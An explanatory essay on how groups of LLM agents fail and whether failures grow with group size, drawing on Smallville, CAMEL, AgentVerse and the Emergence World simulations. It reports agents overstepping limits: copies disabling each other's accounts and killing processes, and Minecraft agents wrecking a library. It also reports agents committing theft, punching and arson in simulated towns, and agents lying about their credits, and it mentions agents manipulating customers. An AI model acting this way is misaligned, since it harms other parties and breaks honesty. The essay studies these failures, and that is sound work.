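# How societies of LLM agents fail, and whether they fail more as they grow

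## What is a society of LLM agents, and what counts as a failure?

A society of LLM agents is a group of computer programs, called agents, that interact over time and affect one another's behaviour. Each agent uses a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to choose its next action. Since 2023 researchers have put agents together in simulated towns, in teams that write software and on social networks of their own. The agents talk, trade, vote and divide up work. They also block one another, agree on wrong answers and break their society's rules. Whether larger groups fail more often depends a lot on what counts as a failure.

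### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Developers train it on a large body of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. They then train it on sample instructions and on people's judgements of its answers, so that it does what users ask. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model, which only predicts in response to an input, from an agent, which reasons, acts and interacts with some autonomy. A model by itself keeps no record of earlier calls.

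The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is an ordinary program that calls the model repeatedly. For each call, it assembles the text the model receives (the prompt), which includes who the agent is, what its task is and what has just happened. It runs the tools that the model's output calls for, such as a web search or a command to walk to the bakery. It also stores text for later calls, and this text serves as the agent's memory.

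In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) define an agent more strictly as a model, a set of possible tool calls, a memory, and a decision function π that turns the agent's history into its next action. At step t, the agent takes the action π(h(t)), where h(t) is its history so far. The environment returns an observation, the harness adds the action and observation to the history, and the loop repeats.

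Two of these loops are connected when one agent's output becomes the other's input. For example, when one agent calls a tool named "speak", its words are added to the other agent's history, and that agent's next action depends on them. Both useful facts and mistakes can spread this way.

### Town, team and open network

In a simulated town, a single party runs all the agents and watches what they do. Generative Agents (2023) was an early case. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a recent one, Emergence World, created by the company Emergence AI. Each agent has more than 120 tools and three kinds of memory, and can hold a job, vote, propose laws, punch a neighbour or set fire to a building. Every agent has to trust the engine that applies the rules, which Emergence AI also runs.

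A team has one principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) and one task. For example, a planner, a programmer and a tester might build an application for the same client. Teams often have an orchestrator, an agent that hands out the work and combines the results. AgentVerse, also from 2023, is a framework for such teams.

On an open network, agents acting for different people or organizations interact, and no one controls all of them. Hyland-Wood and colleagues give the example of a buyer's agent and a seller's agent. Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post, comment and vote, is a much larger example.

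What counts as failure differs across these settings. A team fails if the client does not get the application. A town has no client, so its observers must pick a standard, such as how many inhabitants survive or how many crimes they commit. On an open network, the same outcome can be a failure for one principal and a success for another.

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties a group must have to count as a society, and most of these groups would not qualify.

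| Property | What it requires | A group that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against other agents or the system | A planner, an executor and a reviewer who write code together |
| Rules and governance | The platform fixes what agents may do and see, how disputes end and what follows a violation | Agents that meet on the open internet with no common protocol |
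| Autonomy | The agents themselves make most of the decisions | Trading programs that execute fixed strategies |
| Scale and complexity | A large population interacts over time and produces patterns that its members do not explain singly | Two or three agents that haggle over a price |

Agents can be "individualised" without being different from one another. A thousand traders who all want to maximise their own profit pass the test, because each would pursue that profit at the others' expense. Lee and colleagues conclude that, by this standard, no valid agent society exists yet. The inhabitants of Generative Agents shared cooperative goals and were too few. Moltbook is big enough, but one can't tell from its public posts how much the agents decide and how much their users dictate.

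The definition is awkward for questions about size because it sets no minimum population and excludes the small groups needed for comparison with large ones. Most experiments don't meet it and fit only the looser sense, a group of LLM agents that interact over time and affect one another. The four properties still help in interpreting these experiments. For instance, a team whose members have no aims of their own can provide little evidence about greed.

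### Where a failure sits

A failure is an outcome that falls short of some standard: the principal's task, the group's rules, or the safety of anyone the agents affect. An agent can fail alone, as when it invents a fact or ignores an instruction.

An exchange can fail even when both agents are competent. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four breakdowns that can occur when one agent passes information to another. Roughly, they are missing information (data gap), a term that comes to refer to something else (referential drift), content that arrives garbled (signal corruption), and a receiver that cannot do what the message requires (capability gap).

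A whole population can fail while each agent does something that would be harmless on its own. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report from the company that makes the Claude models, describes several agents that had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One agent doing this would be harmless, but in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

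*Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) defines this last level as "emergent systemic risk", a collective property that arises from the structure of the interaction, does not show up in tests of a single model, and makes the whole system less safe, reliable or accountable. It can appear even if every model is well aligned, that is, behaves as its developers intend. The paper also ties its levels to the number of agents, with two to five at the bottom and dozens to hundreds in the middle. This is less convincing, because the paper reports no experiments and places collusion at the top level, though two sellers are enough to fix a price. It seems more useful to classify failures by where the fault lies than by how many agents are present.

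*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) sorts failures differently, into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents miscoordinate when their aims are compatible but they still get in each other's way. They conflict when their aims clash. They collude when they cooperate successfully at the expense of someone outside the group, so collusion is a failure only by an outsider's standard.

### What agents can be in conflict about

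Agents are in conflict when their claims cannot all be true, or when their aims or orders cannot all be satisfied. For example, two reviewers may disagree about whether a program contains a bug. This conflict is about what is true, so evidence can settle it, such as the result of running the program. If no test is available, a vote or a better-informed judge may be enough.

Two agents trying to book the same appointment for different users may agree on every fact, so evidence can't resolve their conflict. Conflicts over interests and resources need a bargain, an allocation rule, or a sanction (a penalty for an agent that breaks the rule).

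Other conflicts are over authority, the recognised right to make decisions, give instructions or change the rules. Authority differs from power. An agent with administrator access to a computer can lock out every other agent on it, whether or not anyone gave it the right to do so.

Real cases mix these. Anthropic asked three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and told none of them about the others. The copies soon disabled one another's accounts and killed one another's processes. Their instructions were incompatible and nobody had said whose took precedence, though no fact about the program was in dispute.

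### Four ways for failures to grow

"Failures grow with N", where N is the number of agents, may mean that each agent fails more often as the group grows. For example, the same agent might break more rules per day in a group of 100 than in a group of 10. Or it may mean only that the chance of at least one failure in the group rises, which happens even if each agent stays as reliable as before.

Failure may also refer to the resources that coordination consumes. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, varied the size of software teams from 1 to 32 agents and counted the tokens they used. Token use per agent fell until teams had about eight agents and then rose, while total use kept climbing. Token counts don't measure the quality of the software, so a team that uses more tokens is not necessarily worse.

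Finally, a larger group may reach a different outcome even if no agent makes more mistakes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that interaction in a simple coordination game can override the individual models' preferences, and that the effect of group size is non-linear.

Some arithmetic keeps these apart. Each of N agents can pair up with N − 1 others, and counting that way counts every pair twice, so there are N(N−1)/2 pairs. If each agent independently fails with probability p on a given day, the chance that none fails is (1−p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1−p)^N. With p at 1%:

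| Agents | Pairs | Chance of at least one failure in a day | Expected failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 25 | 300 | 22% | 0.25 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 63% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The agents in the bottom row are no worse than those in the top row. But an experimenter who records only whether a run contained a failure will still tend to find that the share of runs with failures grows with N.

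If failures start in exchanges between agents, the number of pairs matters. Suppose every pair has a 0.01% chance per day of a harmful misunderstanding. Then 25 agents can expect 0.03 misunderstandings a day and 1,000 agents about 50, which is some forty times as many per agent, even though no individual agent has changed. But this assumes that every agent deals with every other agent. As Wu and colleagues point out, the number of pairs describes possible links, not actual messages. If each agent talks to the same five neighbours however large the society becomes, the number of links grows in proportion to the number of agents, and the rate per agent stays the same.

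### Why copies do not fail independently

The 22% and 63% figures assume that the agents are independent, but agents that run on one model are not. They have the same training and therefore the same blind spots, and similar prompts lead them to similar actions. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them created a code branch with the same name, "mvp-game-loop".

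*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that, for rough numerical estimates, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. At that correlation, 30 answers are equivalent to 1.10 independent ones, by the usual formula N / (1 + (N−1)ρ), where N is the number of answers and ρ is the correlation. Mixing models helps only to a limited extent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine model judges amounted to about two independent votes.

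Correlation changes the figures in the table above. If 100 agents each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day but always fail together, the chance of at least one failure that day is 1%, compared with 63% if they fail independently. The expected number of failures is still one per day, but all 100 agents fail at once on about one day in a hundred, leaving no healthy agent to notice. A population of copies can therefore go months without a failure and seem safer than a varied population, while being more dangerous.

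Agents in a society will rarely be that uniform, since each builds up its own memory. Anthropic expects agents outside the lab to vary more than its test groups did, but still to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. Contact between agents can make them more alike, because an agent that reads a neighbour's mistake may repeat it.

### What else changes when a group grows

Adding agents usually changes several other things, and any of them could cause failures that an experimenter attributes to the number of agents. Kim and colleagues complain that earlier comparisons often differed in prompts, tools and computing budgets as well as in the arrangement of the agents.

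Computing budget is the easiest to quantify. If K agents talk for T rounds, they make about K × T calls to the model, where a lone agent makes one. They also have to read each other's messages. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) calculates that the group uses as many tokens as KT + (T−1)K(K−1)r separate single answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With two rounds and r at one half, five agents use as many tokens as 20 single answers and ten agents use as many as 65, so doubling the group more than triples the total. An experimenter can fix the total budget, in which case each agent in a larger group gets less, or fix the budget per agent, in which case the larger group gets more in all. Kim and colleagues fixed the total, and they attribute part of teams' poor performance on tasks with many tools to the small budget left for each agent.

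Comparisons between group sizes also need to keep resources per agent constant. If twenty agents fish in a lake stocked for ten, they face scarcity from the first day, and an early collapse would be weak evidence about the effect of group size itself.

When agents read everyone's messages, adding agents also lengthens the context, which is the text a model takes in at each step. A model may lose track of a long prompt regardless of how many agents wrote it.

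How much each agent sees of the others is the subtlest of the four. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) fitted simple formulas to the decisions of LLM agents, then ran the formulas in place of the agents. When all agents reacted to one population-wide figure, such as the inflation rate, the formulas' error shrank in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents, because individual quirks averaged out. When agents reacted to their own neighbourhood, the error stopped shrinking and could grow. Adding agents can therefore affect two societies of the same size quite differently, depending on what their agents see.

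Context length and visibility also can't both stay constant as N rises. Each agent needs a longer context to keep seeing all the others, and with a fixed context length it sees a smaller fraction of the group. An experiment can hold either one constant, or run both versions and compare them.

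## What went wrong in the first simulated societies?

The first societies of LLM agents date from 2023 and ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. Their failures still matter because newer systems repeat many of them, and because the early designs are simple enough to trace each failure to its cause.

### How the inhabitants of Smallville remembered and planned

Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a game-like town called Smallville and filled it with 25 agents running on GPT-3.5. Each agent started with a one-paragraph character description. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, loves his family and has known the couple next door for a few years. At every step, the harness gave each agent a description of its surroundings, the model wrote a sentence about what the agent was doing, and the game turned that sentence into movement on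 a map.

An agent's history soon became too long for the model to read at once. Park and colleagues therefore kept it outside the model, in a list they called the memory stream. Each entry holds a short description of an event, the time of its creation and the time of its last retrieval. When the model had to make a decision, the harness scored every entry:

score = recency + importance + relevance

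Recency shrinks by 0.5% for every game hour since the last retrieval, so a memory not retrieved for a full game day keeps about 89% of its recency score. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model assigns when the memory is created (2 for cleaning a room, 8 for asking someone on a date). Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The harness turns both texts into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and takes the cosine of the angle between them.

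The harness rescales each of the three numbers to between 0 and 1, adds them, and fills the prompt with the highest-scoring memories. For example, a memory of breakfast an hour ago might score 1.0 for recency and 0.1 for each of the other two, for a total of 1.2. A memory of a party invitation received yesterday, with scores of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6, would rank higher because its total is 1.8.

Agents made poor general judgements when they had only memories of single events to draw on. When Park and colleagues asked Klaus, a simulated student, whom he would like to spend an hour with, he chose the neighbour he met most often, though the two only ever passed each other. The researchers added a step called reflection, which ran when the importance scores of recent events totalled more than 150, about two or three times a day. The model read the latest 100 memories and wrote three questions about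 them. The harness retrieved memories relevant to each question, and the model drew conclusions from them. These conclusions also went into the memory stream, so later reflections could build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

Agents also needed plans, because a model that only picks a plausible action at each moment has Klaus eat lunch at 12:00 and again at 12:30 and 1:00. In Smallville, the model drafted a plan for each day in five to eight parts, then split these into hour-long blocks and finally into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. An agent could revise its plan when it noticed something new.

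Park and colleagues tested the design by asking 100 people to rank the agents' interview answers by believability. The full version ranked first, and each component they removed lowered the ranking. They also judged the town as a whole by believability, so a failure in Smallville is mostly behaviour that a person would find odd.

### One election, one party

Park and colleagues ran the town once, for two game days. They gave one agent, Sam, the intention to run for mayor and another, Isabella, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party at her café, then left the agents to talk.

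At the end of the simulation, Park and colleagues interviewed all 25 agents. The number who knew of Sam's candidacy had risen from one (4%) to eight (32%), and the number who knew of the party from one (4%) to thirteen (52%). They traced every "yes" to a conversation in the agent's memory, so no agent had made up its answer. Acquaintance grew faster, from about 50 of the 300 possible pairs at the start to about 222 at the end.

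News of Isabella's party reached twelve other agents, and five of them came. Of the seven who didn't, three said they had other commitments, including a painter who was busy with his next show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to go. The first three hardly count as failures, since people also miss parties because of other commitments. The other four cases look more like a gap in the design, because an agent acts on a remembered invitation only if the model happens to include it in that day's plan.

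### Lost and invented memories

One agent, a painter named Rajiv, had heard of Sam's candidacy but told an interviewer that he hadn't been following the election closely. Another agent, Tom, recalled that he was supposed to discuss the election with Isabella at the party but wasn't sure there was a party. The harness had retrieved his memory of the planned discussion but not his memory of the party itself. This can happen because the harness scores each memory separately when choosing what to put in the prompt, even when one memory makes no sense without another.

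Some agents embellished what they knew. Isabella said that Sam would make an announcement the next day, though he had never told her so. Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*, which was written by an eighteenth-century economist of the same name. Here the model filled gaps with details that its training made plausible. Park and colleagues found outright invention in only 6 of 453 answers about who knew whom.

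The agents also made stranger choices about where to go as they learned about more places. Many had lunch at the café until they discovered a nearby bar, which Park and colleagues had meant for the evenings, and some then went there at midday. Two game days is a short time to observe this problem growing; the run described in *Emergence World* (2026) lasted 15 real days.

Memory problems of this kind also appeared in *GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025), which simulated 70 commuters using a design similar to Smallville's and newer models from the Qwen family. On the first morning, one agent noted that an avenue had been "consistently congested", though it had never travelled there. Another kept having the same conversation with the same partner despite instructions not to.

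Accurate memories also caused problems. One road in the simulation lost half its capacity for an hour on a Tuesday. On Wednesday and Thursday, morning peak traffic on it fell almost to zero at times, even though the road was back to normal. Liu and colleagues point out that real drivers overreact in much the same way, so the simulation may have been realistic here, even though the result was bad for the simulated commuters.

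### Rules that nobody wrote down

Smallville's college dorm had a bathroom for one person. Some agents walked in while another was inside, because dorm bathrooms usually have room for several people and the prompt didn't specify that this one was different. A few agents also went into shops after they had closed at around five.

Park and colleagues suggest writing such norms into the description of each place, for instance by calling the room a "one-person bathroom". This takes little work, but it covers only the norms that a designer thinks of. It also assumes that the agents lack the information, when sometimes they have it. In GATSim, agents scheduled activities for hours that had already passed and planned lunch for 19:00, even though any language model can give the usual time for lunch without help. Liu and colleagues recommend that an ordinary program check each plan against fixed rules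 and send it back if it breaks one. This works for opening hours and for vehicles that can't be in two places, but such a check would be much harder to write for tact.

### Agents that rarely refuse

Isabella received many suggestions for her party, including a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event. These ideas did not fit the character that Park and colleagues had written for her, but she rarely said no. Over time her interests changed, and when an interviewer asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it. The memory stream probably made the change last, since anything she agreed to in a conversation could appear in later prompts as a fact about her.

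Park and colleagues suspect that instruction tuning, which trains a model on sample instructions, made the agents too agreeable. People want a chatbot to go along with reasonable requests, but when characters in a simulated town do the same, they become more alike, which removes much of the reason for simulating 25 of them instead of one.

Two years later Liu and colleagues saw the same thing. Their agents hardly ever turned down a proposal from family or friends, which they attribute to training that persists even when a prompt assigns a different personality. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this explanation. GPT-4o agents told to be disagreeable moved from their opening offer in 90% of bargaining runs but accepted a deal in only 1%. A direct instruction about agreeableness may change an agent's behavior where a rounded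 character description doesn't, though an agent that accepts almost no deals is not much more useful than an overly agreeable one.

Further training looks more promising. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people rate highly, pushes negotiating agents towards early concessions, apart from any weakness in reasoning. If so, different training should help, and *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) reports that it does. Small models explicitly rejected an offer in at most 3% of their actions. After they practised negotiating, the share rose to about 14% in one game and 20% in another, and the rejections usually came with a counteroffer or a reason. Some 2026 models are therefore still too agreeable by default, but developers can change this.

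### Swapped roles and endless goodbyes

Li, Hammoud and colleagues (2023), in *CAMEL*, studied the smallest possible group. One GPT-3.5 agent played a user who gives instructions, and a second played an assistant who carries them out. In one conversation, a stock trader directed a Python programmer who was building a trading program. Li and colleagues generated 25,000 conversations of this type, with no human taking part once they had begun, and found four recurring failures:

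- The assistant started to give instructions, and the user followed them.
- The assistant repeated an instruction instead of carrying it out.
- The assistant replied with a promise ("I will...") and did nothing.
- The two thanked each other or said goodbye over and over. Some pairs recognised the loop and still didn't leave it.

The first and last of these failures probably have the same cause. Chat models learn to answer a human, who steers the conversation and leaves when it ends. In CAMEL both sides were chat models, and only a paragraph at the start of the prompt made one of them the user.

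Li and colleagues put rules against these failures into that paragraph, such as "Never flip roles!", and gave the user a fixed marker for declaring the task finished. They also had the harness end a conversation, without trying to repair it, if the assistant gave an instruction, the user gave none for three rounds, or the total reached 40 messages.

Human judges nevertheless preferred the pair's solutions to a single GPT-3.5 answer in 76% of comparisons, and preferred the single answer in 10%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the pair, because GPT-4, a stronger model, had first summarised the pair's conversation into a final solution.

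Agents still swap roles in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent, on models up to GPT-5. They looked for agents that dropped their role and mirrored their partner. In one case, a customer's agent began to talk like the hotel and proposed a package, which the hotel's agent accepted.

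The swap happened in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the setting. Among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, the average was 32.8%, and more reasoning effort made no difference. The swap typically came after seven or more turns. Explicit warnings in the prompt made it less common but did not eliminate it. Requiring replies in a structured format reduced the rate to 9%.

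About 93% of all runs ended in a completed transaction, and Shekkizhar and colleagues searched only those runs for swapped roles. A developer who counted completed bookings would have counted every case they found as a success, even though the customer may have paid for a room that the hotel wanted to sell.

### Teams that talked themselves out of the right answer

*AgentVerse* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2023) gave its agents a task, so their failures are easier to count. Each team works in a repeating cycle. A recruiter agent reads the task and writes descriptions of the experts needed, and each description becomes the prompt of one agent. The experts decide what to do and then do it. An evaluator compares the result with the goal. If the result falls short, the evaluator sends its comments back to the recruiter, which can change the team before the next round.

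The experts can decide through a horizontal or a vertical structure. In the horizontal structure, all of them contribute as equals and the harness combines their views, for instance in a summary. In the vertical structure, one agent, the solver, proposes an answer and revises it in response to the others' reviews until they agree or the rounds run out. Chen and colleagues used the horizontal structure for work that the agents could divide, and the vertical one for tasks that need a single answer, such as maths and programming. The solver has less power than most later lead agents because it doesn't assign work to the others.

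Chen and colleagues compared these groups with a single agent that went through the same cycle alone. All scores are percentages, though what they measure differs by task:

| Task | GPT-3.5, single agent | GPT-3.5, group | GPT-4, single agent | GPT-4, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 81.1 | 85.1 | 95.8 | 96.8 |
| Writing with required words | 93.6 | 92.3 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| School maths | 82.4 | 80.8 | 96.0 | 95.2 |
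| Logic puzzles | not reported | not reported | 64.0 | 66.5 |
| Programming | 74.4 | 75.6 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

Groups did worse than a single agent at maths with both models and at writing with GPT-3.5. The differences are small. On the 250-problem maths test, the GPT-3.5 group solved four fewer problems than the single agent and the GPT-4 group two fewer, which could easily be chance.

The transcripts are better evidence. Chen and colleagues repeatedly saw a GPT-3.5 agent abandon a correct answer after another agent wrongly criticised it. They attribute about 10% of the maths errors to this, or roughly five problems, which is about the size of the gap. They did not see it in GPT-4 agents. It resembles Isabella's trouble with party suggestions, except that the maths problems had correct answers.

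Programming groups did not have the same problem. Chen and colleagues think the models had seen so much code in training that bad advice was less likely to sway them. The GPT-4 teams also had an extra agent that wrote tests for the code. These tests gave them evidence about who was right, which the maths teams lacked.

### Help, conformity and a wrecked library

Chen and colleagues also put two or three agents into Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build things, and asked them to make items such as paper and bookshelves. The agents planned as equals and often volunteered for extra work. In one game, the plan was for Bob to wait while Alice collected sugar cane, but Bob suggested that they both collect it. In another, two agents who had finished their jobs offered to help a third who was still short of leather.

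The agents also conformed. When one called Charlie stopped collecting leather to craft things nobody needed, the other two criticised him and he went back to it. Chen and colleagues count this as a benefit, and for this task it was. But Charlie changed course because others objected, as the maths agents had. That helps only when the objection is correct, and an agent that always yields can't tell whether it is.

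More worryingly, agents sometimes attacked other agents or destroyed a village library to get materials instead of gathering them. Chen and colleagues give examples but no counts, so it is unclear how common this was.

The cause seems to be a goal with no limits on how the agents could pursue it. After each round, the agents were told only what they were carrying and which sub-tasks they had completed or failed, so an agent that wrecked the library could get the same report as one that collected its materials honestly. Politeness in conversation did not prevent this, because wrecking the library involved no proposal that the agent could accept or refuse. Agents in later simulations still work against others. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which business agents could manipulate customer agents.

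### Why these studies can't settle the question of size

In Generative Agents, Park and colleagues ran one town, Smallville, with 25 agents. Li and colleagues always used pairs. In AgentVerse, Chen and colleagues fixed the team size by task: four agents for conversation, writing and programming, two for maths, and two or three for tasks with tools. Size and task changed together, so a difference between teams of two and teams of four could come from either. Neither Generative Agents nor AgentVerse varied the number of agents to test for failure, so neither shows that failures grow with it. Comparing Smallville's 25 agents with GATSim's 70 doesn't help either, since the models, the map and the daily routines all differ.

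In AgentVerse's one remark about size, Chen and colleagues say they kept the maths teams to two agents because they had noticed that teams with more reviewers had more mistaken criticism and more wrong answers. They give no figures, and individual reviewers may not have got worse. For example, if each reviewer independently objected to 5% of correct answers, a solver that gave in to any objection would abandon 5% of its correct answers with one reviewer and 14% with three.

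Lost memories might also become more common per agent as a town grows, not only in total. By the end of the Smallville run, the average agent knew about 18 of its 24 neighbours. In a town of 100 with the same density of acquaintance, it would know about 73, and the harness would have to find the right memory among many more. Testing this would mean running the same town several times at several sizes and counting the errors per agent. In 2023 a single run with 25 agents took days and cost thousands of dollars, which may be why Park and colleagues didn't try.

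## Why do societies with the same start end differently?

Park and colleagues ran Smallville only once, so nobody knows how a second run with the same 25 agents would have gone. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues at the company Emergence AI describe five societies that the company ran side by side in spring 2026. All five started from the same state, and only the language models behind the agents differed. Two societies died out within a week, two kept every inhabitant, and one lost seven of its ten.

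### One town, five times

Each of the five worlds had ten agents in a town with more than 40 places, including a town hall, a library and a police station. The ten characters and their jobs, such as explorer, conflict mediator and resource strategist, were the same in every world. The worlds followed New York time and weather, let agents read live news, and ran for 15 days without a reset.

Each agent had at least 120 tools, many of which worked only in certain places. To vote, for instance, it had to go to the town hall. Its memory consisted of a log of events, a diary, and a record of its relationships with the other agents.

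An agent's energy fell constantly, and the agent died when it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. Agents could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved grants. They could also beg for credits or steal up to ten from a neighbour.

Written rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the engine did not enforce them. An agent that stood next to its victim and called the theft tool got the credits. The inhabitants had to punish thieves by vote. Any agent could draft a proposal, which passed once 70% of all agents supported it. With ten alive, the proposer needed six others. A passed proposal could amend the town's constitution, move credits, create an agent or permanently remove one.

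Four of the worlds ran on one model each. The fifth had three agents on Gemini 3 Flash, three on Grok 4.1 Fast, two on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two on GPT-5-mini.

### Who survived, and who behaved

The crimes in this table are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks. The totals come from the company's post about *Emergence World*, and most of the rest comes from the paper.

| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
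|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini | 10 | 683 | a moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | many, around 55% in favour | 15 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | none | 0 |
| Grok | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | few proposals, most of them approved | 0 |

The Grok and Gemini worlds had nearly the same crime rate, about 4.6 crimes per agent per day, so the crime rate alone doesn't explain why the Grok society died out while the Gemini world lost no agents. The Gemini world had almost four times as many crimes in total, mainly because its agents lived longer.

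Agents in this town die only if they run out of energy or the others vote to remove them. Theft could have hastened deaths in the Grok world, since a robbed agent may be unable to pay for a recharge. Theft didn't contribute to the deaths of the GPT-5-mini agents. They made proposals but never voted on them, and they failed to do what they needed to survive. Their world would have rated almost as highly as Claude's if crime were the only measure.

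The Claude world looks best on most metrics, though it looks less successful on a close reading. Its agents passed twelve proposals on the first day, including a tax on inactive agents and a rule that public claims must be testable. They went on approving nearly everything, even though the prompt told them not to. The company calls this a "rubber-stamp dynamic". The agents were also ten copies of one model, so their 98% approval is weaker evidence of a proposal's merit than the same approval from ten people would be.

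Claude's agents also lied. Akkil and colleagues used a language model to search every logged action for deception, then checked what it flagged against the record of credits. In the Claude world they confirmed 18 cases of an agent telling others that it had no credits left when it did. That was the most in any world, but the Grok world had four confirmed cases in four days, about the same rate per agent per day. One lie told to five neighbours also counts as five cases, and all the messages flagged in the Claude world came from only about six episodes. Akkil and colleagues' conclusion that a society without crime can still be the worst at honesty is therefore too strong.

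### Chance

Even two runs that use the same model and start identically will differ. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it draws an unlikely one. Emergence AI left this setting at each vendor's default, so two copies of a world could diverge as early as the first sentence an agent spoke.

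The company ran each configuration several times and found that the numbers varied but the kind of ending stayed the same. This is decent evidence that chance isn't the main explanation. If each run ended in one of four ways at random, three runs of one configuration would all match only once in 16 tries, but the endings reportedly matched in all five configurations.

Akkil and colleagues report figures for only one run per world, which they chose as representative, so readers can't tell whether the mixed world usually keeps three agents or whether the number varies, say from one to seven. They acknowledge this weakness, make no statistical claims about which model is best, and ask readers to take the results as illustrations.

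### Memory that feeds on itself

Chance matters more when agents remember what happened. The Grok world's first evening shows how this could work. At 18:25 an agent called Blackbox punched another, Anchor, who hit back within the same minute. About an hour later Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora back. By the end of the day five agents had broken the rules. The prompt listed each agent's relationships, with a heading for tensions, so a quarrel on the first day could stay there every day after that. Agents could also store convictions in a file called the "soul", which the prompt described as overriding everything else.

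Akkil and colleagues think that small early differences grew in this way, and the logs are consistent with it. But all five worlds had the same memory systems, so to find out how much memory contributed, someone would have to rerun the town with the relationship record switched off or wiped halfway through. The retaliation on the first evening would probably have happened even without that record, because it came within seconds.

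They also suggest that an observer could predict a world's ending from its first week, which would help anyone running such a system step in early. The prediction is less impressive here because two of the five worlds were already dead by the end of that week.

### The model, and the company an agent keeps

The design isolates the choice of model better than any other factor. Prompts, tools, map and starting credits were the same in every world, so the models must account for most of the difference between the Claude world and the Grok world. But changing the model changed all ten agents together. An agent in the Grok world ran on Grok and also had nine neighbours that ran on Grok, and either could be the reason it threw a punch.

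The mixed world is the only one that can pull these apart. Akkil and colleagues compared how often agents on each model broke the rules there and among their own kind, as a share of all their actions:

| Model | Rule-breaking in its own world | Rule-breaking in the mixed world |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

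Akkil and colleagues may be right to attribute Grok's large fall to calmer neighbours, but some of it could come from the agents' roles. The three Grok agents in the mixed world were the scientist, the engineer and the intelligence specialist, while Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok world. Each character in the mixed world also had only one model. An experimenter could settle the matter by running the mixed world several more times with the models assigned to different characters.

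The rise for Claude has received more attention than its size deserves. It consists of three actions out of 8,168, in which one agent, Kade, threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had burned down Kade's home twice and the library twice. Retaliation explains Kade's actions as well as the account in the company's post, which is that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Nobody burned down Kade's home in the Claude world, so its good behaviour there is little evidence of how it reacts to arson.

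Still, the episode supports the weaker claim that a model's behaviour among copies of itself doesn't guarantee how it will behave among other models. A company that tested its agent only with copies of that agent would have missed this.

The three Gemini agents in the mixed world behaved very differently, though they had the same model and lived in the same town. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the 237 offences that the paper lists for that world. Anchor committed three, even though it was the only one of the three whose role description called for physical confrontations. Neither the model nor the agents around them can fully explain this difference. Chance, memory or the wording of the other roles could have contributed, but with only one run there is no way to tell which.

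### A prompt that invites trouble

Every world used the same prompt, apart from a line that told each agent which model it ran on. The prompt alone can't explain why the worlds differed, but it may explain why there was so much violence.

Agents had a need called influence, which they could restore by writing a good blog post or getting a proposal accepted. The prompt also listed punching and intimidating others as ways to restore it, and added that physical violence was criminal. A section headed "bias toward action" warned that empty talk used up energy. The description of the arson tool called it an extreme crime and told agents to use it "only if your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". This wording may prompt a model trained on a lot of fiction to play such a character.

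The models could therefore differ more in how they interpret the prompt than in how violent they are. Perhaps Grok and Gemini treated the town as a game in which punching was an allowed move with a penalty, while Claude took the word "criminal" to rule it out. Running the town with a plainer prompt would help test this, since agents that were only treating it as a game should become less violent.

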